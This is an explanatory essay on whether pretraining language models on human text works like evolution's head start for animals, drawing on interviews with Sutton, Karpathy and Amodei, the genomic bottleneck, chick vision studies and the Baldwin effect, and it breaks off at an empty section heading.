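# Human-data pretraining as a stand-in for evolution in AI systems that learn from experience

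## The dispute over language models as a starting point for learning

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Its developers start with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and show it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from text that people wrote. They repeatedly adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next token a little better. Researchers call this stage pretraining and the resulting network a base model. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training makes those that earn reward more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (David Silver, 2016) describes this as learning by trial and error, only from rewards and punishments.

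Researchers disagree about whether pretraining on human text is a good first step toward a general AI. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks it is the wrong place to start. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect superhuman abilities to come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience. Defenders of pretraining usually reply that evolution has already shaped a newborn animal's body and brain, and that pretraining might give a machine a similar head start. Critics counter that a head start inherited from people limits what the machine can go on to learn or discover.

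### The vocabulary, with a cook

A cook who has read every cookbook but never cooked has learned by imitation learning, because she learned what other cooks did in a given situation. What she knows when she first cooks is her prior, which is whatever a learner brings to a task before any experience of it. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose an action in each situation, such as turning down the heat when the butter browns. In a language model, the policy is the network, which assigns a probability to each possible next token.

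Once a cook serves food and watches which plates come back empty, she is doing reinforcement learning. If she uses a thermometer to check whether the roast is done, she gets something like a verifiable reward, which is a reward computed by an automatic check. For a language model, the check is typically whether an answer is correct, a test passes or a proof is valid. If the cook keeps adjusting her cooking for as long as she works, she is an experiential learner. A person who had to work out cooking with no books or teachers would be learning from scratch.

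A cook can learn from tasting her food because evolution, over millions of years, produced a tongue that dislikes bitter things and a brain that can connect a bad taste with an earlier mistake. Evolution is the slow outer loop, and her learning in the kitchen is the faster inner loop it made possible. Much of the argument about language models is over whether pretraining can serve as an outer loop. A pretrained model already has one fast form of adaptation, in-context learning, in which it picks up a pattern from its input without changing its weights.

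### Sutton's case

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation end up far ahead of methods that build in researchers' understanding of the problem. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built around knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, Sutton wrote, the built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but the gains levelled off and the breakthrough came from methods that relied on computation instead. He wanted researchers to build in only the methods of discovery, writing that "We want AI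 agents that can discover like we can".

It is unclear which side of this history pretraining belongs on. The less successful approaches in Sutton's examples mostly used rules and features that researchers designed by hand, whereas a language model learns grammar and chemistry from text. Sutton also credited the later success of deep learning in speech partly to huge training sets. But the text of the internet is still human knowledge, in far larger quantities than earlier researchers could have entered by hand.

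In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton said that language models use massive computation and also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they can improve this way until they reach the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another instance of the bitter lesson.

Earlier in the same conversation, Patel had argued to Sutton that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior is an initial guess about the truth and that next-token prediction provides no standard of truth for such a guess. He also objected that the model lacks a goal, and he considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. His other objection was that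 the model learns from examples of what a person did in a given situation, a kind of data it will never encounter in ordinary life. He proposes an agent with one unbroken stream of sensation, action and reward. Everything the agent knows is a claim about that stream, so it can check its knowledge against what happens next. It has to keep correcting that knowledge because the world is too large for anyone to teach in advance. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning about the company and its particular clients, which no training set covers.

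After the exchange about the bitter lesson, Patel asked again why one could not start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad but in practice always has been, and he speculated that people get locked into the approach. Because this argument is about researchers, it gives some reason to expect that AI companies will stay with human text for too long, but much less reason to expect that a network trained first on human text will learn badly from experience. Sutton's closest evidence for the latter is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that surpassed its predecessor after its makers left out human games.

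### The reply

In October 2025 Patel began *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* by restating Sutton's position in a form he found more persuasive. Most of the computation used for a language model goes into running it for users, and it learns nothing during that time. Its training takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Even its reinforcement learning happens in environments that people build to teach skills they have chosen.

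Patel accepted most of this but disagreed with the conclusion. He borrowed a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had likened training data to fossil fuel in a 2024 talk at the NeurIPS conference. According to The Decoder, Sutskever meant that data is scarce, because "we have but one internet". Patel argued that fossil fuels, though they will run out, were not a dead end for civilisation, since nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Human text might likewise be a readily available intermediate stage. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which learned from human play and still became superhuman. AlphaZero, which used no human games, was even better, and Patel concluded that at sufficient scale human data stops helping much but does no active harm.

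Patel grants that a method needing no initial knowledge will probably win in the end, but his claim is about what comes before that. Developers have used reinforcement learning to bring models to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel says they could not have done so starting from random weights. The claim is plausible, though he cites no failed attempt as proof.

In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy recalled a failed project from OpenAI's early years, when he worked there, to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never does anything worth rewarding, so it has almost nothing to learn from, however much computation it uses. Developers now train such agents on top of language models. The project is a concrete example of what a prior is for, though one project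 from that period cannot establish that learning from scratch is hopeless.

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He pointed out that a zebra runs within minutes of birth without having learned to by trial and error. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer, so imitating internet documents is the practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. He calls the resulting systems ghosts rather than animals because he sees them as a different kind of intelligence with a different starting point.

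Patel, who broadly agreed with Karpathy, objected that evolution seems to supply a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pretraining loads the network with facts but also builds circuits for in-context learning and problem solving. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge, which he suspects is holding the models back, and keep the rest as a "cognitive core". The comparison with evolution therefore fits the circuits much better than the facts.

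In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed pretraining between human evolution and human learning. A language model begins as random weights, while a brain begins with regions already connected to its inputs and outputs. This might be why the model needs trillions of tokens, more than the number of words any person encounters. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in this view, said he did not have the full answer.

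Patel noticed that the order is also reversed. Evolution produced an agent that pursues rewards and can imitate when that is useful, whereas AI companies first build an imitator and then try to turn it into an agent. He acknowledged that this approach might not work.

### The positions in 2026

Sutton has since put his view of prior knowledge more mildly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he appeared with Javed, his former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, which aims to build continually learning agents. Sutton said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. In his view, it and learning "should be friends" but have been enemies in practice, because people attached to existing human knowledge wanted it to win and so played down learning. His 2019 essay made a similar point, which readers tend to forget. He also expects future robots to start from copies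 of earlier robots, which would also give them a head start, but from another machine's experience.

Javed extended the point to language models. He was fine with any amount of pretraining, and with the later training, but objected that the weights then stop changing. He knew of partial exceptions, such as Cursor's code-completion model, which updates from the pooled activity of many users, but he wanted a model that one person can teach something specific.

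This narrows the dispute a good deal. Patel also thinks that continual learning is necessary and missing, but he and Javed disagree about how much has to change. Patel would not be surprised if fairly simple additions to existing models were enough, such as letting a model decide when to fine-tune itself. Javed doubts that anyone can simply start updating an existing model. He would train a new one from scratch, with algorithms that learn how to learn while they take in knowledge, though it could still begin with human text. Sutton has not withdrawn his objection that a prior must be about some truth and that text supplies none.

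### Four versions of the ceiling claim

People who claim that priors from human data cap what a system can learn have at least four different mechanisms in mind, though they tend to present them as a single idea. Evidence against one mechanism may not count against the others.

One argument concerns the supply of data. Silver and Sutton think progress from learning solely from human data is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the internet is finite and that the world is massively bigger than anything stored on it. He called synthetic data, which programs generate to supplement human data, a big mistake. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, where someone would already have to understand the problem to generate the right data. On its own, this is an argument for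 adding experience to human data, which Patel and Amodei also want to do. Amodei also reported in February 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains.

The version about human concepts is more ambitious. It holds that a model that learns to predict what people would say next learns to divide the world up as people do, and may be unable to think outside those divisions. Patel, stating Sutton's case for him, said that a language model trained on text from 1900 would not come up with relativity. This is a thought experiment, and nobody in these exchanges reports having run it. Javed says that scientists who overturn a field build new abstractions out of their own experience, and that current systems lack this skill entirely. Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which its backer Sovereign AI (2026) says aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human knowledge.

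Limited exploration matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy sometimes tries. If a policy finds a successful approach with probability p at each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a hundred attempts, that chance is about 63 per cent if p is one in a hundred, but about one in ten million if p is one in a billion. Pretraining raises p for things people would do, which is the benefit Patel describes, but it may also lower p for things no person would think of. Karpathy told Patel that agents are not very good at leaving the "data manifold", roughly the region covered by what exists on the internet. His remark is consistent with limited exploration, but it is an impression and he gave no measurements.

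Another objection concerns plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning new things after earlier training. Standard training begins with random weights, and in Sutton's account it gradually uses up the variety that this randomness provides. He and his colleagues devised continual backprop, a variant of the usual training algorithm that keeps adding new units with fresh random weights. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the network had already learned. This objection also has the least to do with human data. A network could lose plasticity after long training on weather records, so the fault, if there is one, lies in the training method rather than the use of human text.

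The dispute matters for AI risk because someone who accepts Sutton's original case can conclude that current methods cannot produce a dangerous general agent. The reasoning is that general agents must learn from the consequences of their actions, and language models do not. If pretraining is a usable head start, the lack of experiential learning supports that conclusion much less, because developers might add such learning to existing models. Being limited to human concepts would not by itself restore the argument, because a system with that limit could still have expert knowledge in many fields at once, and people do serious harm with less. Patel expects that if language models reach general intelligence first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's design. Sutton could then be right about the eventual form of AI, and the risk would still come through language models.

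## What evolution gives a newborn animal

Karpathy gave the example of the newborn zebra while arguing to Patel that much of what looks like learning in a young animal is really the brain maturing. He doubts that animals use reinforcement learning for much beyond simple motor skills, and he said he had no idea how evolution gets the weights of a brain into DNA. Neuroscientists have a partial answer, which matters here because pretraining can stand in for evolution only if it gives a model the same sort of thing that evolution gives an animal.

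### What a genome can pass on

A newborn animal's most obvious inheritance is its body. A foal's four long legs and two eyes determine much of what it can try and what it will see. Animals also inherit reflexes, which are complete responses that need no practice. Mice, for example, react defensively to a looming shape overhead, which may help them avoid birds of prey.

The genome also shapes the layout of the brain, such as which region receives signals from the eyes, and the learning rules that strengthen or weaken connections between neurons. It supplies reward signals, which make some things attractive or unpleasant before the animal knows anything about them. For example, sharks are drawn to blood and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. It also biases attention. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them.

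These inheritances leave different amounts to learning. A reflex works at once, but a liking for sweet things is of little use until the animal has learned where to find them. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map from these cells on their first trip outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map comes from the place the rat is exploring.

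The zebra alone is weak evidence of innate skill, because a foal moves its legs in the womb for months and watching it after birth doesn't show how much it learned from that movement. Zador's example of deer mice is better evidence. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

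Zador also explains that evolution favours such skills because animals born with them survive more often and breed sooner. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, and a competitor starts at 50 per cent and takes a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second as long as both end at the same level. Learning is the better strategy when it leads to a higher final level, as it does when the world changes within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

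### Chicks that have seen one object

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has studied what an animal can do with almost no visual experience. It uses chicks, which walk on their first day and can grow up without a parent. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that monkeys, rats and pigeons all need parental care. Seeing a caregiver adds to a newborn's visual experience.

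Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the main experiment in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. Newly hatched chicks imprint, which means they become attached to something they see early on and stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one wall and a new object on the other, and recorded where the chick spent its time. He tested 12 viewpoint ranges, only one of which the chick had seen before.

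The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges as well as the familiar one. Simple image matching cannot explain this, because turning one of these objects could change the picture more than swapping it for the other did. However, *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

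In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested whether a chick must inherit a great deal of knowledge about objects by giving artificial networks the same experience. They rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual agent through them, and recorded 80,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions, or a little over two hours of looking at ten frames a second. They used the images to train vision transformers, networks of the same broad family as language models, starting from random weights.

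The training used no labels. It made the network's internal descriptions of two frames more alike if the frames were less than a third of a second apart, and less alike otherwise. This works because frames that close together usually show the same thing from a slightly different angle. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top of it to tell the two objects apart. Transformers of all four sizes did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest, which had a single layer, did worse than the other three.

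This is good evidence that a general learning rule can produce view-independent recognition in a very poor environment. It is weaker evidence that chicks and transformers start with the same advantages. In the comparison where the transformers matched the chicks, the classifier had learned from labelled images of both objects across eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges, help that the chicks did not get. The researchers also supplied the moving body, the way of looking around and the rule that links successive views. A chick inherits all of these, along with the attachment that makes it approach the object.

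In 2024, Pandey and colleagues extended the result to convolutional networks, which have some assumptions about images built into their wiring. They trained the networks with five label-free methods on 10,000 images per condition, and these networks also learned the task. Models that used time as a teaching signal also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. So for this one skill, evolution may supply mostly a body, a learning rule and a motive, with little stored knowledge of what objects look like.

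### The genomic bottleneck

The genome's size also limits how much detailed wiring it could store. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador rounds this up to 1 gigabyte. The three-gigabyte figure Patel gave Karpathy would be right only if each base pair took a full byte.

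The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and, at a thousand connections each, about 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording where one synapse leads means specifying one of 10¹¹ neurons, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. All the synapses together need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, without counting the strength of each connection. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of it described the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He puts the gap at "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than his own figures give, but the conclusion would hold even if the error were much larger.

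A small enough animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table recording whether each neuron connects to each other neuron would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome could hold around 200 million bits. The wiring is nearly the same from one worm to the next.

A mammal's genome has to hold rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador's more interesting example is to state the rules of Go and specify the network that plays it as well as possible. That instruction is also short, but carrying it out requires a great deal of search or learning.

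The genome is too small to list arbitrary connections one at a time, but a short set of rules might still produce an intricate circuit with a very specific skill, as it evidently does in spiders. The genome's size therefore does not show that newborns know little. But the genome cannot hold a large body of unrelated facts, since these have no short description.

Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. Rules that fit through it have to be fairly general, so they may work in situations that no ancestor met. The wiring of the visual cortex, for instance, closely resembles that of the auditory cortex. He also argues that genomes could have been bigger, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. This is less persuasive because much of a very large genome is repeated sequence.

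### Compressing a trained network

Zador and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory later tried the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They paired a network that did the task with a much smaller one that served as the genome. Each neuron in the task network had a binary label. The genome network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them.

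The researchers trained the working network for a while, fitted the genome network to the resulting weights, and then used the genome network to generate new weights for the next round. They repeated this hundreds of times. They wanted a small genome network that could produce a working network with few errors before any training.

For handwritten digits, the working network had 636,010 parameters and the genome network had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The network grown from this genome classified 94 per cent of digits correctly at "birth", compared with 10 per cent for random weights and about 98 per cent after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, initial accuracy was still 79 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network grown with 92-fold compression started at 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

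Surprisingly, these networks did not learn any faster. On the photographs, a compressed network started further along the learning curve, then followed the same curve as a network that began with random weights. Innate skill and the ability to learn quickly are therefore separable, at least in this set-up, although people who say that evolution gives animals a head start often mean both.

The inherited weights sometimes helped with a different task and sometimes hindered it. A genome fitted to handwritten digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing images, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits. A genome fitted to the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which responds to simple features of an image, the compressed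 version reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers, which are more specific to the original task, made learning slower than starting from scratch.

They found something similar with reinforcement learning. In the HalfCheetah simulation, a jointed runner is rewarded mainly for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced runners that tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, while networks grown from a compressed genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the networks grown from a genome recovered much faster because they had no odd gaits to unlearn. The compression here was only 4.9-fold, but on the video game BeamRider, initial performance held up at compression of up to about 3,500-fold.

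These results are still far from a factor of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not biologically realistic. It copies what one generation learned into the next generation's genome, which animals cannot do, and it finds the genome by the same gradient-based training used for ordinary networks. The experiments do show that a narrow channel can carry a working skill and that it preserves general features better than task-specific ones, but a language model's weights don't pass through such a channel.

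### Which parts of the brain start out blank

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like learning, thinks pretraining is the wrong comparison for evolution. In his view, the cortex, the striatum (a deeper structure involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum are learning algorithms that start with no learned content, while the hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly innate circuits that do not learn. On this view, evolution resembles a search over the network architectures, learning settings and reward functions that an engineer chooses before training begins.

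Byrnes's argument is partly about what should count as knowledge. The brainstem contains a circuit that triggers vomiting when certain signals arrive together, and a person could have this reflex without ever having heard of vomiting. Byrnes would not say that the circuit knows when to vomit, any more than a thermostat knows when to turn on the heating.

One objection is that the folds of the cortex and its inherited long-range connections restrict what each area can learn so strongly that evolution has in effect pretrained it. Byrnes replies that a strong bias is not the same as pretraining. Even if both start from random weights, a convolutional network and a fully connected one will learn very different things from the same images because their architectures differ.

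This distinction fits the chick experiments well, since the vision transformers needed a learning rule and suitable input but no stored weights. It is also compatible with the monkeys' preference for faces, if a crude innate detector directs the eyes and the cortex learns the rest. Zador thinks the cortex starts with more, and that inherited circuitry in areas for faces and language may provide scaffolding for learning particular faces and a particular vocabulary. The two views differ over how specific that scaffolding is at birth, but neither requires the genome to store the finished connections.

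The bottleneck remains even if the innate circuits are confined to a small part of the brain. According to *Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019), the subcortical and brainstem neurons number about a billion out of 86 billion. If each has a thousand synapses, and each synapse takes 30 bits to specify its target, their wiring would still need about 3 × 10¹³ bits, 5,000 times the capacity of the genome, so these circuits must also grow from rules.

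Before a mammal's eyes open, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread across the retina without any light and send signals into the brain. The body thus generates a kind of training data for its own developing visual system. In computer models, such activity alone is enough to form cortical maps and cells that respond to edges. Spontaneous activity in the brain is also statistically similar to the activity that real scenes produce, and the similarity increases as the animal develops.

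Some researchers who study this activity consider it a real counterpart to pretraining. Evolution could have tuned the waves to suit each stage of development, from coarse patterns to fine ones, whereas input from the outside world doesn't adjust to the maturity of an animal's brain. Biologists long debated whether the waves were merely a by-product of growth, but newer evidence suggests they have a function.

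Byrnes accepts that retinal waves may help but thinks they save perhaps a few days of development. They carry very little information compared with an adult brain, and their similarity to real input suggests that real input might work equally well. Replacing the waves with natural scenes would test this, but the experiment is very hard to run because the retina keeps producing waves. The timing of learning may matter more than the extra data. When the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly simulated the visual cortex, his model learned only when he trained the pathway that locates objects before connecting the pathway that identifies them.

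Byrnes also warns against using "prior" to mean only what is in the genes. Ten days of retinal waves contribute to an animal's prior on the eleventh day, and so do ten days of ordinary seeing. When an animal meets a new task, its prior includes everything it has learned so far, which for people includes a great deal learned from others.

### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can also help evolution find good genes, even though nothing an animal learns passes into its DNA. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this with a very small model in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Biologists call it the Baldwin effect.

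Their imaginary animal has a brain with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) arrangements is useful. An animal with 19 connections right leaves no more offspring than one with none right, so evolution without learning cannot approach the useful arrangement step by step. Even an animal that has it by luck will probably not pass it on, because mating mixes its genes with its partner's.

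Hinton and Nowlan then allowed each gene a third form. A gene could fix its connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it as a switch for the animal to set during its life. The animal tried random settings of its switches and stopped if it found the right arrangement. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the simulation had 1,000 animals with 1,000 trials in each life, and animals that succeeded earlier were more likely to become parents.

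An animal with ten connections correctly fixed and ten left as switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, so its chance of succeeding at least once in a lifetime of 1,000 trials is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.62. Without learning, the same ten correct genes would give it no advantage. If an eleventh gene is also correct, the learning animal's chance rises to about 0.86, so evolution can build up the correct genes gradually. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

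At the start, half the genes are switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and only about three animals in the first thousand have none. Those few are enough for the wrong form to disappear from the population within about 20 generations. In the runs without learning, evolution never solved the same problem.

Houghton reports that the population settles with about 55 per cent of genes correctly fixed and 45 per cent still left to learning. With nine switches left to learn, an animal has about an 86 per cent chance of finding the answer in its lifetime, and with only a few left it finds the answer almost immediately. There is then little pressure to fix the last connections in the genome. An inheritance that looks incomplete at birth may therefore be a stable result of evolution, and the animal can still be very good at the task as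 an adult.

The model is deliberately extreme. Hinton and Nowlan say that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have trouble finding a path, and that nobody knows how common such cases are in nature. They also note in passing that the animal has to recognise the right arrangement when it finds it, or it would go on changing its switches. So animals must already be able to recognise success, through something like an inherited reward signal, before learning can help evolution.

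## What pretraining gives a model, compared with evolution

A language model begins reinforcement learning with every weight already set and a large store of facts, unlike the animals in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, which are born with only some of their connections set. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy describes a "cognitive core" that would keep the problem-solving circuits and drop most of those facts.

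### The cognitive core

When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a compact program for building a ChatGPT-style model from start to finish, he found coding models of little help. He had written his own routine for combining the calculations of eight processors, but the models kept suggesting the standard component instead. He thought they had memorized too much of how programmers usually do things. He also said that a model can recite a random sequence after one or two passes, which no person could do. He thought people's poor memory was an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns.

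Karpathy guessed that a very good core, which would look up most facts, might need only a billion parameters, compared with roughly a trillion for the leading models. He thinks the larger models use much of their extra capacity to memorise terrible internet text. When Patel suggested that the core could be even smaller, Karpathy replied that it would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up cannot think in its head.

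Some experimental evidence supports the separation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated how much the model's predictions worsen when its weights shift slightly in a given direction. Shifting the weights in a direction used for many kinds of text moderately worsens predictions on all of them. If the direction is used for only one memorised passage, the shift greatly worsens predictions on that passage but barely affects others, so its average effect over many texts is small. The researchers ranked the directions by average effect over about 20 million tokens of text and deleted the lowest-ranked ones.

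The edited model recited much less of its training text and became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied passage held up. This is roughly what Karpathy would hope for, except that most people would want a problem-solving core to keep its ability to do arithmetic. Because the edit came after ordinary pretraining, it cannot show that a model could have learned to reason without memorising so much.

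*HRM-Text* (2026) bears on that second question. It describes a compact model that did well on two sets of mathematics problems while memorising fewer facts than models pretrained on trillions of tokens usually do. The paper proposes pairing such a reasoning core with a separate store of knowledge, which the model does not yet have. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim and tests how well a model uses facts in a supplied text separately from how well it remembers facts. These results don't show whether a model with fewer memories would stray further from what is already on the internet, as Karpathy hopes.

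### In-context learning as an inner loop

If a prompt lists ten words, each followed by its opposite, and then gives an eleventh word alone, a large language model will usually supply that word's opposite, even though the prompt doesn't state the task and the model's weights don't change. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made this ability, called in-context learning, famous in their 2020 paper on GPT-3. They described pretraining as an outer loop that adjusts the weights over many documents, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within a single document.

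Pretraining produces the inner loop without anyone programming it. Documents are full of repeating patterns, such as a name, a rhyme scheme or the layout of a table, and a network that picks up the pattern early will predict the rest of the document better. Pretraining therefore favours weights that can do this.

Researchers have found some of the mechanisms for learning from a prompt in attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier tokens. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. A function-vector head produces a compact summary of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding that summary to the network's internal activity can make the network do the task without examples.

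In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their output with its average, then tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads substantially reduced performance. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced it about as little as disabling random heads, once the researchers excluded induction heads that also ranked highest as function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training.

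Earlier researchers had credited induction heads, partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads do matter more for that measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three other models.

However, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models needed their induction heads to predict artificial sequences of tokens. With these heads disabled, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and one of 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

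The kind of task may explain the disagreement. Pretraining has already taught a model about opposites, so the ten examples may mostly indicate which existing skill to use, whereas the model has to learn an artificial sequence from the context. If so, "in-context learning" covers both choosing a known task and picking up a new pattern, and only the second is much like an animal learning about its surroundings. The line between them is not sharp, however. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue a pattern in terms of abstract variables, regardless of the specific tokens, and their output resembles function vectors.

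Karpathy mentioned another possible mechanism to Patel. Researchers trained a network on prompts made of x and y values from a line and found that it predicted the next y by something resembling gradient descent, the gradual error correction also used to train its weights. They could also set a network's weights by hand so that it carried out this procedure. Karpathy thinks ordinary language models may do something similar, but said that nobody knows.

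### What each process passes on

| | Evolution | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Selects for | Survival and reproduction | Accurate prediction of the next token |
| Changes | Genes, which shape a body, a brain layout, learning rules and motives | The weights of a network whose design engineers have already chosen |
| Passes on | About 0.75 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes, for a model of 70 billion parameters |
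| Leaves for later | Most of the detailed wiring and all the local facts | Goals, practice at acting and news of anything after the training data ends |

If each parameter takes 16 bits (2 bytes), the model is about 190 times the size of the genome. This ratio understates the difference, because the genome has to specify a much larger network. On the figures in the previous section, recording the connections of a human brain would take about 460 terabytes. Pretraining also sets the model's weights directly, so the network doesn't have to grow as a brain does.

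Pretraining does have a bottleneck, because the weights are much smaller than the training text. Patel used the example of Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Its weights take up 1.12 × 10¹² bits, or about 0.07 bits per token. Identifying one token in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so storing the whole training text that way would take about 32 terabytes, roughly 230 times the size of the weights.

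A network under that much pressure benefits from finding general patterns, much as Zador suspects a genome does. But the genome can hold about 600,000 times less information than the brain's wiring contains, while the network's factor of 230 overstates the pressure on it because internet text is so repetitive. Networks evidently have room to store many passages word for word, since Merullo and colleagues found such passages in them.

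As a model reads a prompt, it stores its intermediate results for each token in a cache, which grows by about 320 kilobytes per token. Patel noted that this is 35 million times more than the 0.07 bits, and wondered whether the difference explains why models seem most intelligent in context. Karpathy agreed that the difference matters. He compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the cache to working memory. He said a model asked about a book gives a roughly correct account, and a much better one if the chapter is in its prompt.

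The factor of 35 million compares storage space, though. The model computes the cache entirely from the tokens and its fixed weights, so a new token can add at most about 17 bits of new information, however many kilobytes the cache stores for it. Measured by new information, the advantage of context is about 230-fold, which is still large.

### How much computation each would take

Pretraining takes much less computation than evolution did. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to build an AI system as capable as a person, using biological quantities as reference points. One was the computation a human brain does from birth to about age 32, which is 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds). Another was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations.

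A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining the Llama model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a few times the lifetime anchor. Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, gives about 10²⁶ for current models. That is much closer to the lifetime anchor, which it exceeds by a factor of a hundred, than to the evolution anchor, which is 10¹⁵ times larger.

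Trask concludes that Sutton's approach would in effect mean rerunning evolution, which would take perhaps more than 10⁵⁰ operations, whereas human text provides the results without that computation. His figure is very rough. It relies on 10³⁰ organisms, nearly all of which must be microbes without a nervous system, and it is a billion times higher than Cotra's. His conclusion also goes too far, because engineers can choose a learning rule and a reward by hand instead of evolving them, as Wood's group did when their vision networks matched newborn chicks. The evolution anchor is closer to an upper limit on the computation that learning without human data might require if the designer had no ideas about what would work.

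### Whether pretraining teaches a model to learn

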